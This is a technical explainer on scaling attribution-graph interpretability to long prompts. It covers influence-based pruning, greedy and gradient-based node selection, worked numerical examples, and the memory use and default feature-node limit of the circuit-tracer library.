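Automation could change this. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model labels and groups features. The study tested it on 15 reference graphs from Hanna and colleagues and found the annotations useful. However, the grouping step ignores each feature's layer and position, and the flow of influence between features. This may do little harm on a short prompt, but position matters much more on a long one, where the same name or number can appear in many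 places with different roles.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, instead groups features by how they respond to a set of targeted prompts. Its author reports medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts and low confidence that it extends to long chains of reasoning. Automated reading may make longer graphs practical, but the tests so far don't establish that it does.

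#### The choice of behaviours

A short prompt is enough for many of the behaviours Anthropic studied, and a longer one would only add nodes to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say they designed simple prompts to exercise basic capabilities, such as factual recall, analogies and arithmetic. They chose small-number addition because it is one of the simplest things most language models do well.

Neither paper gives this as a reason for keeping prompts short, so it remains an inference. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes from that quarter. They call these examples a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. They don't break the success rate down by length, so readers can't tell whether the failed prompts were longer than the successful ones.

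Several other situations on their list of failures are common in long texts:

- The answer copies a word from earlier in the text. The graph then has an edge from that word to the output and little else, because the method doesn't explain attention.
- The reasoning extends over sentences or paragraphs, with no single token that settles the outcome.
- The model goes through many internal steps. The tracing loses some information at each one, and the losses compound.

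When someone asks a model a question about a 20-page contract, the answer is often of the first kind, with a date or a clause copied from the document. A summary of the contract would be of the second kind. The March 2025 method would explain little about either, even with unlimited computing power. This may be the strongest reason to doubt that scaling up the software alone would have made long prompts worth tracing.

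Anthropic did use longer texts in the cosine and law-school examples, but both had an obvious token to trace. Lindsey and colleagues say that they started their chain-of-thought examples with a clear guess about the result, and that this made the task easier than a real audit would be.

### The shape of a pruned graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that pruned graphs often keep nodes at all layers for the last position, but typically only in the early layers for earlier positions. They think this means the model fetches information from earlier tokens in its first layers and then does much of the remaining computation at the last position.

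If longer prompts follow the same pattern, their pruned graphs should grow more slowly than their full graphs. In an invented example where pruning keeps 60 nodes at the last position and 4 at each earlier one, a 10-token prompt would keep 96 nodes and a 1,000-token prompt would keep 4,056. The pruned graph would be only about 42 times larger for a prompt 100 times longer. Most positions in a long document may also not affect the next word, and if pruning removed all their nodes, the graph would be smaller still.

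However, the observation comes from prompts of up to about a hundred tokens. Lindsey and colleagues say the shape is common but not universal, and they don't report how many of their graphs have it.

Anthropic's couplet example shows that a model's output can depend on what it computes at an earlier position. The first line ends with "grab it", and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the line break, before the model writes the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features there and added one for "green", the probability of the last word changed. The same intervention at any other position had no effect. In several other cases, they found important information stored at line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. A long document has hundreds of such positions, and the model might use many of them to store conclusions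 about the text so far.

The type of transcoder probably affects the shape too. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in layer 1. The information about Copenhagen persists through the later layers in both cases, but the cross-layer graph shows it only in layer 1. Graphs from per-layer transcoders would therefore probably keep nodes at more layers in the earlier positions and grow faster with prompt length.

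Freezing the attention patterns also hides some activity at earlier positions. In the question about World War II, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that appear to mark the correct option, and interventions showed they were crucial to the answer. The graph omits this step because the features seem to work by drawing the model's attention to that option. Kamath and colleagues later found support for this explanation. The pruned graph can therefore omit an important feature at an earlier position. This matters in long documents, where much of the difficulty lies in finding the right passage to attend to.

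The shape also doesn't save computation by itself, because researchers see it only after computing and pruning the graph. To save computation, they would have to leave out the later layers at earlier positions from the start. On the couplet, this might have removed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, and with them the evidence that the model had planned its rhyme.

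## Pruning a full graph, or building only its most influential part

A full attribution graph is too large to read even for a ten-token prompt, and by ten thousand tokens it can't be stored either. Ameisen and colleagues describe a method for each problem. Pruning computes the whole graph and then discards most of it, which makes the graph easier to read. Their greedy method, meant for longer prompts, computes only the part that seems to matter, which also saves computation. Both methods rank nodes by influence, a node's estimated total effect on the output over all paths through the graph.

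### Ranking nodes by influence

An edge weight measures only a direct effect. A feature for cities in Texas might have no direct effect on "Austin" and still matter a great deal, because it activates a Texas feature that does. Influence is meant to capture this. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it from the adjacency matrix and prune in six steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, so that suppressing a node counts as much as activating it.
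2. Divide each row by its sum. Each entry of the new matrix, A, is the share of one target's input that comes from one source.
3. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Take the rows of B that belong to the logits and average them, weighted by each logit's probability. This gives one influence score per node.
5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top until they account for 80% of the total.
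6. Normalise the remaining graph again and score each edge by its share multiplied by the influence of its target. Keep edges from the top until they account for 98% of the total.

The "Austin" feature in the earlier example has inputs of +3.0, +2.0, −0.5 and +0.7. Their absolute values add up to 6.2, so their shares are 48%, 32%, 8% and 11%.

The powers of A in step 3 account for longer paths. As *SCAN* (2026) explains for a similar pruning method, each entry of A² takes all the two-step paths between a pair of nodes, multiplies the two edge weights along each path, and adds up the products. A³ does the same for three-step paths. *Circuit Tracing* describes step 4 correctly in its text, but its pseudocode multiplies B by the logit weights from the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero if implemented as written.

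A small invented graph illustrates the arithmetic, with three tokens ("capital", "Dallas" and "is"), six features in four layers, and one logit ("Austin") with a weight of 1. Each row below gives the shares of one target's input after step 2. A dash marks an edge ruled out by the order of layers or positions.

| Target | say Austin | say a capital | Texas | verbs | Texas cities | capitals | Tokens | Errors |
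|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit "Austin" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| say Austin (layer 4, "is") | – | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| say a capital (layer 3, "is") | – | – | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Texas (layer 2, "Dallas") | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| verbs (layer 1, "is") | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Texas cities (layer 1, "Dallas") | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |
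| capitals (layer 1, "capital") | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A real graph would have small numbers in place of the zeros. To find the influence of a node, go through its targets, multiply each target's influence by the share it receives from the node, and add up the results. Working down from the logit:

- say Austin: 0.50
- say a capital: 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.25
- Texas: 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.40
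- verbs: 0.08 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.155
- Texas cities: 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20
- capitals: 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175

Texas would rank third by direct effect alone, behind "say a capital", but its indirect route through "say Austin" moves it up to second. The edge on that route scores 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 before the second normalisation.

The six influences add up to 1.68 because a path counts once at every node it passes through. Keeping 80% of the total is not the same as keeping 80% of the paths, so Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as percentages of influence only "very roughly speaking". If we rank only the features, without tokens and errors, the 80% rule keeps three of them ("say Austin", "Texas" and "say a capital"), because a fourth would bring the total to just over 80%.

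### The cost of calculating influence

Inverting a general matrix with N rows takes on the order of N³ operations. For the 235,000 features of a 1,000-token prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The program would also have to store B, which is as large as A.

The inverse is unnecessary because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop and every path has a limited length. In the 18-layer model, whose CLT has 17 layers, the longest path has 18 edges, going from a token through one feature in each CLT layer to a logit. Every power of A above the eighteenth is therefore zero, and the sum ends there. *SCAN* gives the closed form on the condition that the norm of A, a measure of its size, is below 1, which ensures that an infinite sum converges. A layered graph does not need this condition because its sum is finite.

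Pruning also needs only the logit rows of B. The hand calculation above finds them directly by going through the nodes from the last layer to the first and using each edge once. For the same 1,000-token prompt, this takes at most N² (55 billion) operations, 235,000 times fewer than computing the inverse. The backward passes that produce the matrix take far more computation than this.

In practice, most influence travels along short paths. For one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length from token to logit of 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

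### What the thresholds keep

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for a prompt about an invented acronym, at four node thresholds. They measured each pruned graph's completeness score, the share of influence-weighted node inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. In this test, they counted inputs from pruned nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
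|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The prompt appears to be "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which has about eight tokens. At 106 nodes per token, its full graph in the 18-layer model would have about 850 nodes, so the default keeps roughly one in 15. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% removes 181 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. Lowering it to 70% removes only 28 more nodes but reduces completeness by another 0.12, which is more than four times as much per node removed, on average. The default seems a sensible stopping point for this prompt, though Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep important paths while leaving a graph that people could read.

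Across Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If a tenth of the nodes remain, about a hundredth of the possible edges remain, and the edge threshold only has to remove four in five of those. Ameisen and colleagues say that the exact figures depend on prompt length, but do not say how.

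Later studies use similar settings. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps 95% of the influence carried by features, which typically reduces a graph from 600–5,000 features to 200–700.

Pruning makes a graph faster to read but doesn't reduce the number of backward passes, because the program needs all the edges before it can rank the nodes. If pruning removed 90% of Haiku's feature nodes at 1,000 tokens, the program would have run more than 210,000 backward passes for nodes that it then removed.

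### Building the graph back from the output

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a greedy method that avoids most of this waste. The row from one backward pass includes edges from nodes whose own inputs are still unknown, so the program can rank a feature before running a backward pass for it.

The method starts with backward passes from the logits. It then estimates the influence of every node from the matrix rows it has so far, treating each unexplored feature like an error node, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It runs backward passes from the k most influential unexplored features, adds their rows to the matrix, and estimates the influences again, repeating these steps until it has explored a target number of nodes.

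The table below shows this process on the small graph, with k = 1 and a target of three features. Each column gives the estimated influences after one more pass.

| Feature | After the logit | After say Austin | After Texas | After say a capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say Austin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| say a capital | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Texas | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| verbs | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.155 |
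| Texas cities | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| capitals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |

After the first pass, "say a capital" ranks above Texas. The pass from "say Austin" reverses the order, so the program explores Texas next instead of "say a capital". Re-estimating matters less here than it would with a target of two, because both features are among the final three.

The greedy method takes four backward passes, one for the logit and three for features, compared with seven for the full graph. The matrix has four rows instead of seven, each with 21 columns for six features, three tokens and twelve error nodes, so it shrinks from 147 cells to 84. The three features it explores are the same ones the 80% rule picked from the full graph.

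The partial graph traces much less of the influence on "Austin" back to the prompt. In the full graph, 71% of that influence reaches tokens and 29% ends in errors. In the partial graph, only 25% reaches tokens, 22% ends in errors, and 53% stops at the three unexplored features. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that reaches tokens the replacement score. It is stricter than completeness because it doesn't count paths that are only partly explained.

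The savings are much larger on long prompts. The table below assumes a target of 5,000 features and Haiku's average of 235 active features per token.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes | 23,500 | 235,000 | 2.35 million |
| Share explored | 21% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Reduction in backward passes | 4.7× | 47× | 470× |
| Memory, full matrix | 2.2 GB | 221 GB | 22 TB |
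| Memory, 5,000 rows | 0.47 GB | 4.7 GB | 47 GB |

With a fixed target, the number of passes doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Each pass covers more positions in a longer prompt, so the total work grows in proportion to length instead of with its square, though it grows faster than that once attention accounts for most of the computation. Memory also grows in proportion to length, because each row needs a column for every feature that the program might explore next. Hanna and colleagues' library offers a limit of this kind.

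A large k uses the GPU more efficiently because it runs more passes in each batch, but the program then picks many features from one set of estimates, and the next round would have ranked some of those features lower. With k = 2 in the small graph, the program would explore "say Austin" and "say a capital" together, before it had calculated how much Texas mattered.

### Scoring every node before computing edges

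A different approach is to estimate the importance of every node first, and then compute edges only among the most important ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the MLP neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder. The model has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons at each position, so running a backward pass for each one would take too much computation even on a short prompt.

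They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as for an attribution graph, and also treat each neuron's nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier. One backward pass from the output then gives a derivative for every neuron at every position. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by that derivative. Unlike the passes that compute edges, this one continues through the MLPs between the neuron and the output, so the score includes indirect effects. Attribution patching, an earlier method that Neel Nanda described in 2023, also ranks a model's components by gradients. AtP*, a 2024 refinement from Google DeepMind, corrects some cases in which the gradients miss important components.

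For their main test of edges, Arora and colleagues keep the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which leaves at most about 500,000 possible edges. To judge a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A circuit with about a tenth of the candidate edges kept over 80% of that preference. The prompts were fragments such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to choose between "have" and "has", so the result is little evidence about long texts.

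For the Dallas question, they use a threshold instead of a count and keep neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the total score of the top five logits. This leaves 257 neurons. They pick out 23 of these that fall into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", much like the features Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that labels the neurons automatically, uses the same threshold and runs the passes in larger batches. It traced 10,000 addition prompts in about six hours on four GPUs, or under nine GPU-seconds per prompt.

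On the small graph, this approach would take five passes: one to score all the features, one for the logit and three for the survivors. The greedy method takes one fewer, but here every feature's score takes account of the whole graph from the start, and the program can compute all the edges in one batch. The matrix is also smaller because it only needs columns for the survivors. For 1,000 neurons it takes 4 MB, whatever the length of the prompt.

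The same scoring should work for transcoder features, since the local replacement model is linear as long as the same features stay active. But the scores would differ from influence because gradients keep the signs of the effects. A feature that raises "Austin" by 2 along one path and lowers it by 2 along another gets a gradient score of zero. Influence uses absolute values, so it would rank that feature highly. Gradient scores are closer to the effect of removing the feature, while influence is better for finding mechanisms that compete with each other.

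### What selection can miss

#### Many weak contributions

Suppose a 1,000-token review has one mildly negative feature at each position, and each contributes 0.05% of the score for the word "disappointing". Together these features account for half the score, but each falls far below a 0.5% threshold, and a greedy program would add any single feature that contributes 1% before any of them. The 80% rule would handle this better because it keeps as many nodes as it needs, but the graph would have hundreds of nearly identical nodes.

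The same could happen with the tone of a conversation or the language of a document, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. In short prompts, the evidence is spread over fewer positions, so tests on them are unlikely to reveal the problem.

There is some evidence that influence comes from far back in the text. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated each one most strongly, and measured which tokens were responsible. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. A second test identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position more than half of the time. These tests used passages of at most 128 tokens and measured how far away the sources were, not whether many weak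 sources added up. Still, they suggest that a program can't safely save work by searching only the last few positions.

#### Nodes behind unexplored nodes

The greedy method can also miss a very influential node. In the small graph, "Texas cities" has an estimated influence of zero until the program explores Texas, which does no harm because Texas ranks high. But suppose one early feature supplies 80% of the input to each of 100 later features, each with an influence of 0.004. The early feature's influence is 100 × 0.004 × 0.8 = 0.32, which would put it near the top of almost any graph. If the program reaches its target before it explores any of the 100, its estimate for the early feature stays at zero and it leaves that feature out.

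Scoring every node first would find this feature, provided that its effects don't cancel. But the 100 features in between would be pruned, so the early feature would have no path to the output. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which builds graphs with one node per layer and token, warns that pruning can disconnect a graph, and keeps only the nodes and edges on a path that ends at the prediction. Under that rule, the early feature would again be left out.

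Edges that measure total effects instead of direct effects would restore the connection, but Arora and colleagues found such edges less faithful than direct edges in their neuron circuits.

#### Measuring what is missing

The greedy method does have one useful safeguard, an upper limit on the true influence of any unexplored feature. The limit is the total influence that currently stops at unexplored features. It holds because all the quantities in A are positive or zero, so an estimated influence can only rise as the program explores more nodes, and any increase has to come through features that are still unexplored. In the small graph the limit is 0.53 after four passes, which is too high to rule out much. In the example with 100 weak features it would be at least 0.4, a clear sign that something could be missing.

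A program could therefore continue until this total fell below, for example, 5%, instead of stopping at a fixed count. This would guarantee that no single missed feature had an influence above 5%. But the number of passes would be unpredictable, and on a long text with many weak contributions it might approach the number needed for the full graph. The guarantee also wouldn't cover groups of features that matter only together.

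### How well influence predicts the effect of removing a feature

All of this assumes that influence is a good guide to what matters in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this in their 20-prompt test by switching off the features one by one. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change in the output probabilities better than the weight of its direct edge to the logit, which was a better predictor than the feature's activation. This supports re-estimating influence when choosing which nodes to explore, rather than simply taking the strongest direct edges.

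They also tested the influence of features on each other. When they switched off one feature and recorded the activations of later ones, the effect sizes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

A correlation of 0.72 is good enough for choosing candidates, but there are reasons for caution. The experiments hold attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so they can't detect features that matter because they direct attention. Ameisen and colleagues also note that under these conditions an experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, and that the real test is whether the indirect effects match. Indirect effects match less reliably, because although the local replacement model and the original respond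 in similar directions one layer after a disturbance, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), the differences grow considerably over later layers. Influence may therefore be a worse guide for long prompts if they involve longer chains of steps.

Ameisen and colleagues do not give the lengths of the 20 prompts. The examples they plot come from the paper's case studies, which are short, so this test provides no evidence that the correlation holds at 1,000 tokens. Repeating the full test at that length would take about 88,000 runs of the 18-layer model for a single prompt, though a random sample of a few hundred features would give a rough answer.

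They also report no comparison between a greedy graph and the full graph of the same prompt. This comparison would be computationally feasible at 100 tokens and would directly measure how many of the top features the greedy method misses.

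## The circuit-tracer library: memory use and the limit on feature nodes

Circuit-tracer is an open-source library that lets anyone with a suitable GPU compute attribution graphs for open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as fellows at Anthropic, which released it in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the first models studied with it were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta.

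Hanna and colleagues warn that on long prompts, the active features slow down tracing and make the adjacency matrix too large to handle, so the library lets users limit the number of feature nodes. But the matrix is only one of five things that use memory, and the limit barely reduces the other four.

| What takes up memory | Growth with prompt length | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | None | 16-bit numbers, or moving weights off the GPU |
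| Transcoder weights | None | Loading decoders from disk when needed |
| Saved activations | Linear, but quadratic for attention patterns | 16-bit numbers |
| Batch of backward passes | Linear | A smaller batch |
| Adjacency matrix | Quadratic, or linear with a feature-node limit | A feature-node limit |

The default settings in this section come from the README for version 0.5.0 of a separately maintained copy of Hanna and colleagues' library.

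### Model and transcoder weights

On a short prompt, the weights take up most of the memory. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, which take 5.2 GB as 16-bit numbers and twice that as 32-bit numbers. Hanna and colleagues note that a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. The table below gives estimated sizes at 16 bits for four transcoder sets that work with the library. Each estimate comes from multiplying the number of encoder and decoder vectors by their length, which is 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B.

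| Transcoders | Encoders | Decoders | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PLTs with 16,000 features per layer | 2 GB | 2 GB | 5 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT with 426,000 features | 2 GB | 26 GB | 5 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT with 2.5 million features | 12 GB | 156 GB | 5 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B, PLTs with 262,000 features per layer | 175 GB | 175 GB | 54 GB |

The first two sets have the same number of features, but the CLT's decoders need 13 times as much memory. Lindsey and colleagues point out in their joint review that the number of decoder weights in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers.

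By default, the library leaves the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed. This works because very few features are active on any one prompt, and the graph doesn't use the decoders of the others. Hanna and colleagues say that the memory needed is then similar to that of the model alone, which seems right for the first two rows of the table. In the third, the encoders alone take more than twice as much memory as the model, and the program can't skip any of them because it has to run an encoder to tell whether its feature is active. Version 0.5.0 also has an option to load encoders only when needed, so the GPU doesn't hold them all at once. Something like this is unavoidable for the Gemma 3 27B set, whose encoders would fill two 80 GB GPUs.

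Loading decoders on demand makes some of this memory depend on prompt length. In a 26-layer model, a CLT feature has 13.5 decoder vectors on average. With 235 active features per token, loading the vectors for every feature node at once would take 1.5 GB for 100 tokens and 15 GB for 1,000. The program could instead load them a few layers at a time, but this would require more reading from disk.

The offload setting moves parts of the model to the computer's ordinary memory or to disk while the GPU isn't using them. This also slows the run, since the weights have to be loaded back onto the GPU for each use. Users with more GPU memory can offload less and run larger batches.

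The precision setting offers 32-bit numbers and two 16-bit formats. Switching from 32 to 16 bits halves the memory for weights and activations. One of the 16-bit formats, bfloat16, has only two or three significant digits, so the edges into a feature no longer add up exactly to its pre-activation. The rounding probably matters little for the strongest edges, but it could change the ranking of features with nearly equal influence.

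### Activations, batches and the matrix

For Gemma 2 2B, the saved MLP inputs and outputs take about 240 MB for a 1,000-token prompt at 16 bits, which is small compared with the model's weights. The attention patterns grow faster because each head has an attention weight for every pair of positions. Across 26 layers of eight heads each, they would take about 0.4 GB at 1,000 tokens and 42 GB at 10,000.

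The batch of backward passes is easier to control. By default, the library processes 256 targets at a time. At 1,000 tokens, their gradients at a single layer of Gemma 2 2B take 1.2 GB at 16 bits, and the total is larger if the program keeps values from several layers. *CodeCircuit* (2026), a study of whether graphs reveal errors in generated code, uses a batch of 64 on a single GPU, which needs a quarter as much memory. Tracing 7,500 features then takes 118 batches instead of 30. This should slow down short prompts much more than long ones.

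A feature-node limit reduces the number of rows in the matrix but not the number of columns. With 7,500 rows and 235 features per token, the matrix takes 0.7 GB at 100 tokens, 7 GB at 1,000 and 71 GB at 10,000.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) make this worse. At the 1,352 features per token estimated earlier for Gemma 2 2B, 7,500 rows of the matrix take 4 GB at 100 tokens and 41 GB at 1,000. Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, offers free machines with 15 GB of GPU memory and 12.7 GB of ordinary memory. If the program kept the matrix in ordinary memory, the matrix would fill that memory at about 310 tokens.

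### How the limit works

Hanna and colleagues' paper describes the limit as an option, but the command-line tool in version 0.5.0 applies it by default, at 7,500 feature nodes. Someone who traces a long prompt without changing the settings will therefore get a partial graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same limit, and *CodeCircuit* uses a slightly higher one of 8,192.

The library uses the greedy method to choose features until it reaches the limit, so with the default settings a graph takes at most 7,510 backward passes, ten of them for logits. Features that are not chosen get no backward pass and do not appear in the finished graph.

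Pruning happens afterwards and, by default, keeps 80% of the influence in the already partial graph. If the 7,500 features carried 70% of the influence in the full graph, pruning would keep roughly 80% of that 70%, or 56% of the full graph's influence.

The missing features can also make a graph look more complete than it is. In an invented example, a logit gets 50% of its input from features within the limit, 30% from features outside it and 20% from error nodes. If the program drops the 30% and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, features seem to supply 71% of the input and errors 29%. When Lindsey and colleagues score pruned graphs in the joint review, they avoid this problem by adding each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position. If the program did the same with features outside the limit, the logit would get 50% of its input from features and 50% from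 errors, which is less misleading because the graph doesn't explain where the second half came from.

The limit applies only to feature nodes. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so each token also adds 26 error nodes and a token node. These error and token nodes outnumber the 7,500 feature nodes at about 280 tokens and reach 27,000 at 1,000 tokens. A reader would see many of them if pruning didn't remove them.

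Users can make better use of the limit by choosing what to explain. By default, the graph uses the 7,500 features to explain up to ten logits. Hanna and colleagues also let users trace the difference between two logits, such as "Austin" minus "Dallas". A feature that raises both equally then has no direct effect on the target, which leaves more room for features that raise one more than the other. This could help on long prompts, where many features may raise the logit of any plausible continuation.

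### How much of a prompt 7,500 features cover

At 235 active features per token, 7,500 feature nodes are enough for every feature in a prompt of about 32 tokens. On longer prompts, the share of features included falls in inverse proportion to length. The table below uses four averages from the earlier comparison of transcoders, under the same assumption that each average stays constant throughout the text.

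| Active features per token | Longest prompt covered in full | Share at 100 tokens | Share at 1,000 tokens | Share at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 (18-layer model, CLT) | 85 tokens | 85% | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| 235 (Claude 3.5 Haiku, CLT) | 32 tokens | 32% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 360 (Qwen3-8B-Base, TopK CLT) | 21 tokens | 21% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,352 (Gemma 2 2B, PLTs) | 5 tokens | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

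If the estimate for Gemma 2 2B is right, the default limit covers only about half the features of the 11-token Dallas prompt. People have still found readable circuits in short prompts, which suggests that the share of features covered is a poor measure of what a graph contains.

#### The share of influence

The share of influence is probably much higher, because the program selects features by influence. How much higher depends on how unequal the features are. If all features had the same influence, 3.2% of them would carry 3.2% of it. Suppose instead that influence is inversely proportional to rank, so that the second feature has half the influence of the first and the hundredth has a hundredth of it. The top k of N features would then carry about

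(ln k + 0.58) / (ln N + 0.58)

of the total. With k = 7,500 and 235 features per token, this gives 89% at 100 tokens, 73% at 1,000 and 62% at 10,000. A prompt 100 times longer would lose less than a third of the influence covered, even though the share of features falls by a factor of 100.

Influence was even more concentrated in the acronym graph that Ameisen and colleagues pruned at four thresholds. Its top 27 nodes, about 3% of the total, carried 70% of the influence, compared with the 53% that the formula gives. If a 1,000-token graph were equally concentrated, the default limit would also cover around 70% of its influence, but one prompt of about eight tokens is weak evidence that it would be.

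How concentrated the influence is also varies within a single model. *DifFRACT* compared 86 graphs from an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. For target features in the image stream, a few features carried much of the influence. For targets in the text stream, influence was more evenly spread, so it took a larger fraction of the features to reach 80% of it. Language models may differ in the same way between tasks. Looking up one date in a contract might depend on a few features, while judging the contract's tone might depend on thousands.

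#### Where the limit starts to remove useful features

Lindsey and colleagues' joint review gives another way to estimate when the limit matters. They varied transcoder sparsity and the amount of pruning, and measured the replacement score, which is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens. For a given final graph size, they got the best results when the transcoders had about 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted to keep and pruning removed the rest.

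By that rule, a graph from a transcoder with 235 active features per token should keep about 24 to 47 of them after pruning. A limit of 7,500 features would hold all of these for prompts of up to 160 to 320 tokens. In longer prompts, it would remove features that pruning would have kept. This is a rough guide, because the tests behind the rule used 260 curated prompts and small models, mainly GPT-2. The limit would be enough for longer prompts if many of their positions don't affect the answer.

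The rule also conflicts with the simplest way to save memory, training sparser transcoders. When a transcoder has fewer active features, the limit covers more of the prompt. But if the transcoder is already as sparse as the final graph should be, the graph explains less of the output than a pruned graph of the same size.

#### Whether anyone has measured it

Hanna and colleagues don't report how much influence the feature nodes kept under their limit account for at any prompt length. The joint review lists as an open question how attribution graphs scale to thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens, including whether a few positions would dominate such graphs or the computation would be spread over many. How concentrated the computation is largely determines whether a fixed limit is a good approximation.

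The measurement would take little compute for prompts of moderate length. A 100-token prompt with 235 features per token has 23,500 feature nodes, so its full graph takes only about three times as many passes as a graph limited to 7,500. Researchers could compute both graphs for a few dozen varied prompts and calculate what share of the full graph's influence those 7,500 features carry. For longer prompts, they could double the limit and check whether the most influential features change. If those features stay the same, that would be encouraging, but many weak contributions could still be missing from both graphs.

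### Model sizes and running times

Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work went up to 2 billion. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The weights of a 14-billion-parameter model take 28 GB at 16 bits, which leaves 12 GB of the 40 for everything else, and they wouldn't fit at 32 bits.

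The library runs on a single GPU, so the model has to fit there or be offloaded part of the time. Arora and colleagues split the model across several GPUs in their own code for tracing neurons, which let them trace a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Splitting the weights makes room for larger models and indirectly helps with long prompts by leaving more memory free on each GPU.

Later versions of circuit-tracer support larger models. The README for 0.5.0 lists transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 models require NNSight, an alternative to the library's default software for running models. NNSight supports far more models, but it is slower and uses memory less efficiently. When Hanna and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, NNSight also couldn't offload the model during tracing. Without offloading,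 Gemma 3 27B would take up 54 GB of an 80 GB GPU before the program processed any tokens.

Published running times are scarce and come from short prompts. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia's website, which runs the library, produces an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B in a few seconds. Nobody seems to have published a plot of running time against prompt length.

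Version 0.2.0, from the summer of 2025, added support for CLTs and unspecified "memory improvements" (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The two changes are probably related, since the decoders of a CLT are so much larger.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced support for per-layer TopK transcoders, which make the size of a graph predictable. With 10 features in each of 30 layers, for example, every token would add 300 feature nodes, so the default limit would cover 25 tokens in full.

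### Neuronpedia's limits

Neuronpedia had a stricter limit on prompt length than the library itself. When it added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens for that model, little more than half the length of Anthropic's longest published prompt. Memory was the obstacle, since Lin, who runs the site, expected to raise the limit after adopting and testing the memory improvements from version 0.2.0. But a public website has to serve many users with a fixed set of machines, so its limit doesn't show how long a prompt a researcher could trace with a dedicated GPU.

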